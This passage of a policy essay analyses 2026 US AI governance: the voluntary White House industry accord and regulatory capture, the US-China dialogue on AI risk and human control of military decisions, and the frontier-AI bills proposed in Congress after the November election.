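Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The accord doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". In June he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, so the accord moved further towards letting companies supervise themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

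The accord includes only the easier parts of what Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier. It provides for an outside auditor, which is a weaker check than an evaluator working inside the company, and for regular meetings about standards, which need not address the pace of development. The accord is closer to what a reluctant developer could accept than to what the most worried developer had proposed, so it shows the first half of the sign of capture.

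The second half is missing, because many experts and campaigners kept asking for binding rules. The accord may still make their work harder, since a politician who wants to avoid legislation can now say that the companies have agreed to audits. The administration has at least set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies publish those standards, outsiders can see whether the standards require anything the companies were not already doing.

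Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argued against regulation by warning of capture. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports his warning that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. He has a point, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. But European officials suspected American CFC producers of a similar motive in 1987, and the controls still protected the ozone layer. A rule can benefit a company and also be necessary, so Ferguson's warning is a reason to design it carefully and to hear from experts with no stake in the company. Ferguson is also investigating several developers under existing law, so he isn't simply acting on the industry's behalf.

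### The dialogue with China

Trump was more willing to discuss AI's risks with China than to regulate American companies. On 25 September, after he met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

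Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In China's account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

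These words resemble the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. But both governments had ordinary military reasons to fear a machine starting a war, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unless officials publish what they read beforehand, nobody can tell whether the researchers changed a policy or described one that both militaries already wanted.

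Both governments kept competing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubted the friendlier relationship would survive the chip restrictions and an unfinished trade deal.

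An incident channel does little to create the mutual confidence that an assurance game requires. Washington can learn through it that a Chinese system has escaped, but not whether a Chinese company is about to train a much more powerful one. The exchange on testing could help more, because experts from each country would learn how the other side judges danger.

### Congress after the election

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

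Members of Congress have proposed or promised several bills on the most advanced models. Crowell & Moring describe these:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
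| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down; the homeland security secretary could order it after certain catastrophes |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist |

The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act is the closest of these to the Clean Air Act's provision on ozone, but the commerce secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas the ozone provision requires only that harm be reasonably anticipated. CFCs would have failed the imminence test in 1987, when most of the expected damage was decades away. The risk of losing control of AI might also fail that test until it was too late for a suspension to help.

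The FRONTIER Act also shows both influence and capture. Experts wanted its audits and incident reports, while companies wanted its limits on state laws, which would have lasted three years under the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the delay, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

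On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force and preempt only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month. Trump could also veto the bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need roughly 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The timing suggests that voters did more than researchers to change the bill, since the election altered the balance of power and no new scientific finding appeared in those weeks. It is hard to tell what worried the voters because the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together. In the same election, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and water. Some of them may have been voting against higher electricity costs and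 have no opinion on loss of control over AI.

One of Trahan's additions, which is easier to trace, would require developers to disclose any work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audits. The clause is unlikely to have come from a campaign against data centres. It reflects the danger that Chan and colleagues wrote about in September. Three of them worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, so even here Congress would be acting on a warning that came partly from the companies it wants to regulate.
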